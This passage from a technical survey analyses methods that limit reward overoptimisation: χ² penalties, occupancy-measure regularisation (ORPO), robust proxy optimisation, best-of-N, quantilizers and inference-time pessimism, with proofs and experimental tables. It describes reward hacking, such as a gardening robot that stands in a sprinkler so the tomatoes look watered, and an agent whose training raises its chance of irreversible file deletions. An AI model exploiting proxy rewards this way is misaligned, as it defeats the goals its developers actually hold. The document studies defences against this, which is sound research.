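The two methods perform almost equally well in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO. χPO does better when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries became almost useless, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. χPO is therefore less sensitive to poor settings, but the experiment provides no good evidence that its best model is better than DPO's best.

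χPO did not escape overoptimisation either. At β = 0.05 its win rate fell by more than eight points between the first pass and the fourth.

An implementation detail weakens the link between these results and the theorem. The density ratio of a whole summary is a product over its tokens, so it can become enormous, and the term t then swamps everything else in the link. Huang and colleagues found training unstable and used a more general link,

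t^α + γ ln t

choosing α from ¼ and 1, and γ from 0.1 and 1, by a small search at each β. They also capped the first term at e²⁰. Their list of settings gives values of 1.25 and 2 under the name α, which fit the two options only if the list records 1 + α. On that reading, just one of the six rows, β = 0.05 with two passes, used the true χPO link. The others used α = ¼.

With α = ¼, the largest density ratio grows roughly as the fourth power of R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the ratio is on the order of 100,000, compared with 21 for a χ² penalty and 485 million for KL. Most of the experiment therefore tested a penalty between χ² and KL. The search also tuned two more settings for χPO than for DPO.

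The judged summaries came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Judging them can reveal whether the model's main answer has deteriorated, but not whether a rare exploit has risen to a probability of a few per cent, the change that a χ² penalty restrains most strongly. Huang and colleagues presented χPO at ICLR 2025 as a theoretical algorithm, and the evidence supports that description better than a claim that it is ready for general use.

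### Larger models and borrowed data

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested χPO on models seven to eight times larger. They used it as a baseline for their own method, PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data. PEPO then favours responses that all of these policies consider likely, by using the lowest adjusted probability that any of them assigns. A third method, SFT+DPO, adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the DPO objective. The models answered general instructions from the AlpacaEval2 benchmark, and the scores are win rates against the model before preference training:

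| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 1.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.3 |
| SFT+DPO | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly works at this scale. It beat SFT+DPO by ten points on Mistral and roughly matched it on Llama, while PEPO did better on both. Each score comes from the method's best epoch, however, so the table does not test the resistance to overlong training that χPO showed on summaries.

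Barla and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the dataset. Its responses came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4, whereas χPO's theorem assumes they came from the reference policy. The error bound depends on how the new policy differs from the policy that produced the data. If a response is common under the reference policy but absent from the data, its density ratio stays near 1, so the χ² penalty has little effect on it even though the implied reward may be badly wrong. This mismatch is common because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

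PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing who wrote the data, and it achieves the better dependence on coverage without tuning β. But it applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for text of any length. χPO's guarantee avoids this problem because it depends on the number of candidate policies rather than the number of responses. Neither theorem covers the usual situation, in which a large network learns from text that another model wrote.

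## Limiting the states an agent visits instead of its next action

An agent that takes many actions in a row can stay close to its reference policy at every step and still reach situations the reference policy almost never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a type 1 diabetes simulator, where the agent sets a patient's insulin doses. The proxy reward emphasises the cost of insulin, so training makes slightly smaller doses more likely. At each step the trained policy chooses doses much as the reference policy does, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They propose penalising the difference between the situations that the two policies reach.

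### A small change that adds up

Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment with four states to prove that the problem is general. In the version below, an agent that starts in Good or Bad stays there forever. An agent in Safe can stay or move to Ruined, which it can't leave. The true reward at each step is +1 in Good and Safe and −1 in Bad and Ruined. The proxy reward matches the true reward in Good and Bad but swaps the values for Safe and Ruined.

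Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. This discount factor, γ, has the same effect as a 1% chance that the run ends after each step, so a run lasts 100 steps on average. The agent starts in Good or Bad with probability 0.375 each, in Safe with probability 0.249 and in Ruined with probability 0.001. The reference policy leaves Safe with probability 0.01 per step, and the trained policy with probability 0.02.

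The **occupancy measure** of a policy is the discounted share of its time that it spends in each state s taking each action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The shares sum to one, and the policy's average reward is the average of the reward over them. Adding up the actions gives the share for each state:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's share | Trained policy's share |
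|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | +1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Safe | +1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Ruined | −1 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

Average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.083, and average true reward falls from 0 to −0.083. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages 0.0003 nats per step, so a penalty on it would need a weight β above 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. If runs are ten times longer and both probabilities of leaving Safe are ten times smaller, the average divergence falls tenfold but the loss of true reward hardly changes. A penalty on any f-divergence between action distributions, with any fixed way of weighting it, therefore fails to prevent this loss in a long enough version of the environment.

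Averaging over steps causes part of the problem. The total KL over a run is about 0.03 nats in both versions, and this total limits how far the occupancy measure can move. An occupancy measure describes one randomly chosen moment of a run, and discarding the other moments can't increase a divergence. The KL between two occupancy measures is therefore never more than the discounted sum of the KL at each step. This is another reason to count total KL, as Cohen and colleagues advise.

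But the total can also be far too strict, because large differences in action may have no consequences. Suppose an agent has two buttons with the same effect. The reference policy presses each half the time, and the trained policy always presses the left one. The action KL is 0.69 nats per step, or 69 nats over 100 steps, although the agent visits the same states. The divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is zero if they cover only states, and 0.69 nats for a run of any length if they cover both states and actions.

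### A bound based on correlation

Limiting occupancy can protect true reward if the proxy reward correlates with it under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if this correlation, r, is above zero. To calculate r, they subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy's occupancy measure, divide by its standard deviation under the same measure, and average the product of the two rescaled rewards. In the four-state environment, r is 0.5 because the two rewards agree for three quarters of the reference policy's time and disagree for the rest. The trained policy still earns less true reward than the reference policy, so it counts as reward hacking.

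The condition does not restrict the proxy in states that the reference policy never visits. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on reference behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9.

Measure the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy in these standard deviations, and let χ² be the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

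true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proof subtracts r times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy reward. Under the reference policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz bound used for extreme rewards then limits how far the proxy gain can exceed r times the true gain to at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

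For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8, the χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. The penalty is √0.36 = 0.6, so the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. For the trained policy in the four-state environment, the bound is −0.12 and the actual change is −0.083.

Training can therefore maximise

(average proxy reward) − λ × √χ²

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The weight is 0.44 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. In the four-state environment the trained policy would score −0.06. The reference policy always scores zero, so the exact optimum can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy.

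However, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. No policy with a given χ² can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations, and the bound is positive only for a policy that achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is about 87% when the correlation is 0.5. This may be impossible if much of the variation in the proxy comes from things the agent can't control, such as where it starts. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

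### Estimating the ratios with a classifier

A language model outputs the probability of each action, but how often a policy visits each state is usually impossible to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancies with a discriminator, a network trained to classify which policy a sampled state-action pair came from. If each policy supplies half the samples and a perfect discriminator gives a 90% probability that a pair came from the trained policy, that pair is nine times as common under the trained policy as under the other.

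Each iteration of their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), runs both policies, trains the discriminator on the results and averages the estimated ratios to get χ². It then subtracts (λ/√χ²) × (ratio − 1) from each step's proxy reward and updates the policy with PPO. The penalty falls on the steps that lead to unusual states, and PPO also discourages the earlier actions that caused them.

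The algorithm discards the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ², and it clips the penalty on each step, to keep a few huge ratios from dominating. Without clipping, training crashed with numerical errors, but raising or lowering the clipping level tenfold made little difference.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. Two were the insulin simulator and the traffic simulator with the blocked on-ramps. The third was a pandemic simulator, where the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. The fourth was a small grid world, where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth was RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter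 one stood in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
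| χ² over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² over states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| KL over states only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

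Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped most in the glucose environment, where the action penalties gave no improvement over the reference policy and the occupancy penalties did nearly as well as training on the true reward. The gain in the traffic environment was small. The evidence for choosing χ² over KL is weaker. χ² was clearly better in the tomato environment, but when the penalty was on state occupancy alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic environments, although its traffic results varied enormously between seeds.

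A developer could not have chosen the penalty weights this way, because doing so requires the true reward. In three of the four simulated environments, the best weight for χ² over states and actions was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which matches the theorem's recommendation only if r is 0.98. In the glucose environment, a weight of one standard deviation gave a true reward of −113, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, a weight that high rules out reward hacking at the exact optimum for any positive r, so errors in the discriminator or the policy optimisation must have left the trained policy far from that optimum.

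### One prompt, many tokens and tools

The language model column has no occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are the same for a single prompt and response. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy can't influence which states it visits. Every f-divergence between occupancy measures then equals the same divergence between response distributions, averaged over prompts.

Treating each token as a separate action changes nothing for KL, because the state is then the text so far, which includes every earlier token. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the KL at each token. They don't prove this for χ², which is not a sum of per-token terms.

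In the language model experiment, χ² was easier to tune than KL. It beat the reference policy at every tested weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. GPT-4o mini also compared the responses with the reference policy's. The χ² policies won 52% to 54% of comparisons on every seed. The KL policies won a median of 51.5%, but only 12% on one seed.

This experiment does not quite test χ² against the usual reverse KL penalty, because the training code put the K3 estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues showed that K3, used this way, gives the gradient of forward KL. The χ² term was also in the loss, and its gradient is the gradient of forward KL plus half the gradient of χ². So the experiment shows only that adding a χ² gradient to a forward KL gradient helps.

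When a model uses tools, a small change in its actions can again have large consequences, and a large change can have none. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands in a session, and training raises the chance of an irreversible deletion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per command. The chance of a deletion during the session rises from 2% to 18%, at a total KL of about 0.25 nats. Now suppose instead that each command has two equivalent phrasings, which the reference policy uses equally often, and the trained policy always uses the same one. The files end up the same as before, but the KL is 139 nats. A KL limit of 10 nats would forbid the change in phrasing and allow the increase in deletions. A χ² limit of 1 on the state of the files at the end of the session would allow the change in phrasing and forbid the increase in deletions.

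This advantage depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' replies, the total KL over the agent's tokens equals the KL between transcripts, because the tools respond to a given history the same way under both policies. An occupancy limit helps only if the developer compares something, such as the contents of the files, that leaves out harmless differences. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to behave differently for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test either kind of agent.

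### Training against the worst plausible reward

The bound holds for every true reward with correlation r to the proxy, but it isn't the tightest possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) finds the worst true reward with that correlation for any given policy and trains the policy against it.

In standard deviations, a true reward with correlation r equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The change in occupancy has a total size of √χ². The part that raises the proxy has a size equal to the proxy gain, so by Pythagoras's theorem the rest has size √(χ² − proxy gain²). In the worst case the remainder points directly against that rest, which gives

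true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the earlier case, with a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new bound raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.375 to 0.46. In the four-state environment, the new bound is −0.083, which exactly equals the actual change in true reward, so the true reward there is the worst one possible.

However, the new bound is positive for exactly the same policies as the old one, because both equal zero when proxy gain² = (1 − r²) × χ². The robust method therefore can't certify any improvement that the original bound doesn't. It can only give a better estimate of the improvement's size and lead to a different choice among those policies.

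Liu and colleagues also found a fault in ORPO. Its discriminator received too few updates in each cycle to estimate the ratios well, so trained policies still visited states that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced this and improved ORPO's worst-case results. The proven bound on the error of the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no states that only the trained policy visited, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events. This weakness is serious because a χ² penalty should be strongest in rare states.

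Across the same five environments, with five seeds each, the robust method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and a competitive true reward. The worst-case comparison favours the robust method because it optimises that quantity. The evaluation excluded trajectories that entered states the reference policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit, and separately reported how often they occurred. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic environments used 1,000 possible true rewards sampled at each of several correlations. The robust policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

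A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in traffic. This assumption narrows the set of possible rewards, and a developer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward used features left out of training.

### Knowing the correlation, and the limit on capability

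Both methods need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

A developer could estimate r by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but the estimate can be far too high if the sample misses rare disasters. Suppose true reward has a variance of 1 in ordinary situations and a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy. Adding a one-in-a-million situation with a true reward of −1,000, which the proxy scores as average, doubles the variance of true reward and lowers r to 0.64. A sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss that situation.

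Even with r known, the bound excludes policies that are much more capable than the reference. If an agent learns to reliably reach a situation that the reference policy reaches once in a million, χ² is about a million. Suppose that proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 under the reference policy and a correlation of 0.9 with true reward. The proxy gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations, so the bound is positive only if χ² is below about 58. Under that limit, the agent could reach the one-in-a-million situation at most 0.8% of the time, even if that situation were desirable, such as finding a cure or a proof. The method therefore suits tasks that the reference policy can already do fairly well.

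This calculation does not apply to a proxy that is zero except in that rare situation. Such a proxy has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so reaching the situation every time raises it by 1,000 standard deviations, and the bound can be positive. But r then depends entirely on how good the rare successes really are, and a developer who samples the reference policy will hardly ever see one.

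## Limiting coverage when sampling: best-of-N and its corrections

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N responses drawn from the reference policy. It limits density ratios without any training, because it makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under that policy.

### Best-of-N is a ratio cap

Best-of-N can return a response only if at least one of the N draws produced it. The probability of this is at most N times the response's reference probability, whatever its reward score. The same bound holds for any set of responses, so best-of-N satisfies a ratio cap of N.

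The divergences have exact formulas if no two responses have the same proxy reward and each response is very rare. Let u be the share of reference probability that scores below a given response. If one of the N draws is this response, it is selected when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the selected one, so the response's density ratio is N·u^(N−1).

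The KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln u over the winning responses. Their values of u have density N·u^(N−1), under which ln u averages −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The coverage coefficient is the average squared ratio over the reference policy's responses, which is the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1, or N²/(2N − 1). Subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

For large N, the KL is about ln N − 1 and χ² is about N/2. The table gives these values, along with the highest probability a one-in-a-million response could reach under best-of-N and under any other policy with the same divergence.

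| N | KL (nats) | χ² | Best-of-N | Any policy with the same χ² | Any policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4,999 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.64 |

Best-of-1,000 keeps the response's probability just below 0.001, while another policy with the same KL divergence could produce that response almost half the time. A developer who knows only the KL of best-of-N therefore knows little about how well it restrains rare outputs.

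Best-of-N also uses only the order of the rewards. A response with an enormous reward wins no more often than one that barely beats the rest, so the cap holds even when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Tied rewards lower the divergences. For example, if a checker accepts 10% of the reference responses and best-of-N picks at random among those it accepts, the KL never exceeds 2.3 nats, however large N is.

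The cap applies to one round of selection. If a system builds an answer in ten steps and keeps the best of four candidates at each step, the cap on the whole answer is 4¹⁰, or about a million, even though it draws only 40 candidates.

### How close best-of-N comes to the KL optimum

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-N with the policy that earns the highest average reward under a KL limit. They assumed that the reference model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' fixed scores. For responses of m tokens, they set the KL limit to m·δ nats and N to e^(mδ). As m grows, the two methods earn the same average reward per token, and the KL divergence between them shrinks to zero per token, though the total divergence need not shrink.

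The proof uses a general fact about policies within a KL limit. If such a policy earns g less average reward than the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimum is at most g/β, where β is the penalty weight that would give the same optimum. Two policies with nearly the same reward and the same KL limit must therefore be similar when β is not too small.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations with random distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods stayed within 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

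These results are compatible with the figure of 0.48 in the table, which is a worst case over all policies. The KL-optimal policy reaches it only if one rare response has a far higher reward than all others. When the reward is a sum of many small token scores, no single response stands out that much.

The optimal policy and best-of-N can still differ greatly at the highest scores. If proxy rewards are normally distributed and the KL is 5.91 nats, the optimal policy raises the average reward by 3.44 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24. Yet the optimal policy gives the top-scoring millionth of responses a total probability of 0.094, while best-of-1,000 gives them 0.001. The optimal policy's density ratio keeps growing with the reward, but the ratio under best-of-N cannot exceed N. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the two methods also agree on how often atypical outputs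 occur, but this limit seems to rule that out for unusually high rewards.

### Quantilizers

Best-of-N doesn't get the highest average proxy reward that its ratio cap allows. Under a cap of M, a policy gets the highest average by keeping the top-scoring 1/M of reference probability, multiplying all of it by M and dropping the rest. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising a reward, and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. The agent samples at random from the top fraction of a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as an imitation of human behaviour.

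The appeal of a quantilizer is a bound on harms that nobody has specified. Let c(y) be the cost of response y, which is never negative and which the proxy reward may leave out entirely. Since no density ratio exceeds M,

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ M × Σ π_ref(y)·c(y)

If the trusted distribution causes 1,000 units of damage once in a million responses, its average damage is 0.001 units per response. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% makes no response more than 100 times as likely, so its average damage is at most 0.1. The designers don't need to know which responses cause the damage. Any policy that guarantees this hundredfold limit for every possible pattern of damage must also satisfy the cap on each response's probability, because all the damage could come from a single response. No policy with the same guarantee can therefore earn more proxy reward than the quantilizer.

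The guarantee is weak if the trusted distribution has a high average cost. If that average is already 1, the bound for the top 1% is 100. The bound also does not establish whether the top fraction is any better by true reward.

A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many responses and picking at random among the highest-scoring ones. With 10,000 draws and a random choice among the top 20, the ratio cap is 500 and the average response lies at the 99.9th percentile of proxy reward. Best-of-1,000 reaches the same average percentile, but its cap is twice as high. χ² is 499 for both, and the quantilizer's KL is slightly higher, at 6.21 nats. If the developer keeps the fraction fixed, more draws make the approximation more accurate without loosening the cap, whereas every extra draw in best-of-N loosens it.

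### Why more samples can make the answer worse

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.9. One in a thousand is an exploit with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The rest are poor and score 0 on both. Best-of-N returns the exploit whenever it appears among the draws:

| N | Good response | Exploit | Poor response |
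|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.004 | 0.408 |
| 24 | 0.972 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

True reward peaks at N = 24. Finding that number requires knowing how common the exploit is, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Take any good policy as a comparison, with coverage coefficient C. Let R be the highest possible reward, ε the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses, and L the logarithm of R/ε. Once N is somewhat larger than C·L, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

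R·C·L/N + ε·√N

The term with N in the denominator accounts for the risk that none of the draws is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The term with √N accounts for reward errors and follows from the bound on average error in the analysis of χ² penalties, because the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is about N/2.

Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows as ε^(−2/3) and a shortfall that shrinks as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no method limited to sampling responses and looking up their scores can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·ε·√C, for C of at least 16. They also give a method that matches this bound up to a constant, so its shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to ε. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the best achievable guarantee improves tenfold, but the guarantee for best-of-N improves less than fivefold. For every N, they construct a case in which best-of-N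 does no better than the ε^(2/3) rate, even though a good policy with a small coverage coefficient exists.

Best-of-N does much better when the comparison policy's largest density ratio, M, is small than when only its average ratio is. Each draw from the reference policy can serve as a draw from the comparison policy with probability 1/M, so the chance that none of N draws does is at most e^(−N/M). If a tenth of reference responses are correct and the comparison policy always answers correctly, M is 10, and 50 draws leave about a 0.5% chance that none is correct.

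A policy's largest density ratio to the reference policy can be far above its average ratio, the coverage coefficient. For example, if a policy gives a particular one-in-a-million response 0.1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference policy, its largest density ratio is about 1,000, but its coverage coefficient is only about 2. Best-of-N needs a large N to imitate such a policy fully, and a large N allows errors on all the other responses.

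### Sampling from the chi-squared optimum

Huang and colleagues correct best-of-N with an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the policy that training with a χ² penalty would produce, without changing the model's weights. That policy gives each response the probability

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where r is the proxy reward and the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to one. (This is the earlier formula for the χ² optimum, with c equal to λ − β.) The algorithm has to estimate c and then draw from the resulting distribution.

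To estimate the cutoff c, the algorithm draws N responses and finds the value at which their weights, max(0, (r − c)/β), average 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and five responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If all five had positive weights, c would be the mean score minus β, or 0.4. The lowest score is below 0.4, so the algorithm drops that response and solves for c again with the other four. The cutoff rises to 0.475, then to 0.567, and settles at 0.6 when the top two responses remain. Their weights are 2 and 3, which average 1 over all five responses. The calculation is fast because most of the time goes to sorting the scores.

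The algorithm then uses rejection sampling. It draws responses from the reference policy one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − c)/β. In the example, with R = 1, the largest possible weight is 4. A response that scores 0.8 has a 50% chance of being accepted, one that scores 0.9 has a 75% chance, and one that scores 0.6 or less is never accepted. The algorithm returns the first response it accepts. The chance of drawing and accepting a response is proportional to its reference probability times its weight, so accepted responses follow the target distribution, apart from the error in c.

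In the case with the one-in-a-thousand exploit, a β of 0.1 gives a good response 99.4% of the time and the exploit 0.6%. Rejection sampling needs about six draws on average, and a larger sampling budget doesn't make the exploit more likely. A β that is too small can still ruin the result. The exploit's share rises to about 10% at β = 0.001, and at β = 0.0001 the target distribution contains only the exploit.

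Huang and colleagues prove that, for any β, the shortfall has a bound of the same form as the one for training with a χ² penalty, provided that N is at least a constant times (R/β)·ln(R/(βε)). Choosing β = ε/√C again makes the bound proportional to ε·√C. Above this minimum, the bound does not depend on N, so drawing more samples does not weaken it. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees.

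With the best β, the required number of samples grows roughly as R·√C/ε. For R = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that is 400 samples before constants and logarithms, compared with about 140 for best-of-N at its best setting. Some extra sampling is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that any method with the better guarantee needs at least about 1/ε samples in the worst case.

Rejection sampling suits the χ² optimum particularly well because the number of draws it needs grows with the largest density ratio, and that ratio can be far higher under a KL penalty with the same β.

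### When pessimism helped

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice college questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and simulated each method 50 times by resampling from them. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single response from the reference model. It covers two of their four reward models, the weakest (an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ArmoRM, with 8 billion). Standard errors are between 0.8 and 2 points.

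| Reference model | OpenAssistant: best-of-8,192 | OpenAssistant: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every reference model worse, while adding pessimism led to a small gain or no change. With the stronger reward model, pessimism brought no benefit and lowered Mistral-7B's result by about ten points. On one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. In that case, best-of-N picks a correct answer once N is large enough, and pessimism only hinders that selection.

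The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β for each case, while best-of-N uses a fixed, very large N. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two performed similarly. They attribute this to the tasks, in which answers are simply right or wrong. The best policy then samples correct answers in their reference proportions, so its largest density ratio equals its coverage coefficient, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to have a larger advantage where quality varies more finely, as in the correctness of whole proofs, but did not test this. A trial on 128 general instruction prompts was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

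The evidence supports using InferenceTimePessimism mainly as protection against choosing too large an N. In the experiments, its accuracy changed less than best-of-N's as N grew, over a range of β values, but avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually required tuning β instead of N.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* tries to set the degree of caution automatically from the scores that each prompt produces. It uses the Tsallis divergence, a family with an order α that approaches KL as α falls to 1 and equals χ² at α = 2. Each sampled response gets the weight

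[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

where r is the proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the penalty weight. The method then picks a response at random in proportion to these weights. With λ = 0.1, a response with the top score outweighs one that scores 0 by a factor of 22,026 as α approaches 1, by 36 at α = 1.5 and by 11 at α = 2.

To choose α, the method estimates how densely the best scores crowd towards the maximum. It takes the √N highest-scoring responses, divides the next response's distance from the maximum by each of theirs, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the three best responses lie 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 below the maximum and the next lies 0.08 below it, the ratios are 8, 4 and 2, and the estimate κ is 1.39. The order is then

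α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts, so a typical prompt gets α = 1.5. When many responses score close to the maximum, κ is large and selection becomes more cautious. When high scores are rare, it behaves more like a KL penalty and pursues them.

The paper justifies this rule with an upper bound on the loss of true reward. Compared with linear weights, exponential weights add more to the bound's error term when many responses score near the top, and more to the gain when high scores are rare.

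The experiments used three reference models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the same kinds of mathematics and college questions. A 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 805 general instructions, with a reward model's score used in place of true quality. Each trial drew N responses, from 1 to 1,024, from a pool of 4,096 per prompt (12,600 for the instructions), and each result averaged ten trials. In many configurations, the true reward of best-of-N peaked and then fell as N grew, while that of the pessimistic baseline levelled off early. *Best-of-Tails* outperformed all the baselines for Mistral-7B on MATH with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. It roughly matched best-of-N for Llama-3-3B on the college questions and matched the pessimistic baseline for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K.

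The pessimistic baseline may have looked more conservative than it should have. At α = 2, the formula above gives the weight 1 + r/λ, and the algorithm normalises by dividing by the total weight instead of raising a cutoff. For the five responses that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with λ = 0.1, the top two together receive a probability of 0.63, whereas InferenceTimePessimism gives them all of the probability at the same setting. However small λ is, dividing by the total makes a response that scores 1 at most twice as likely, relative to the reference, as one that scores 0.5.

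The method also has a conceptual weakness, because its estimate uses only proxy scores. Many responses may score near the maximum because the prompt is easy and most answers are right, or because the reward model overrates a common mistake, and the method applies the same caution in both cases. The estimate is also noisy. With N = 1,024 it uses only 32 scores, which gives a standard error of about 18%, and the paper warns of high variance when N is below 50.

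### Whether sampling can find the good answers

A ratio cap restrains good answers as much as bad ones. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 solves it at most once in a thousand, even with a perfect checker. The success of any sampling method therefore depends on how much probability the sampled model gives to good answers.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. For a target policy π and a sampled model m, it is

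Cov_N = the probability, over responses y drawn from π, that π(y)/m(y) ≥ N

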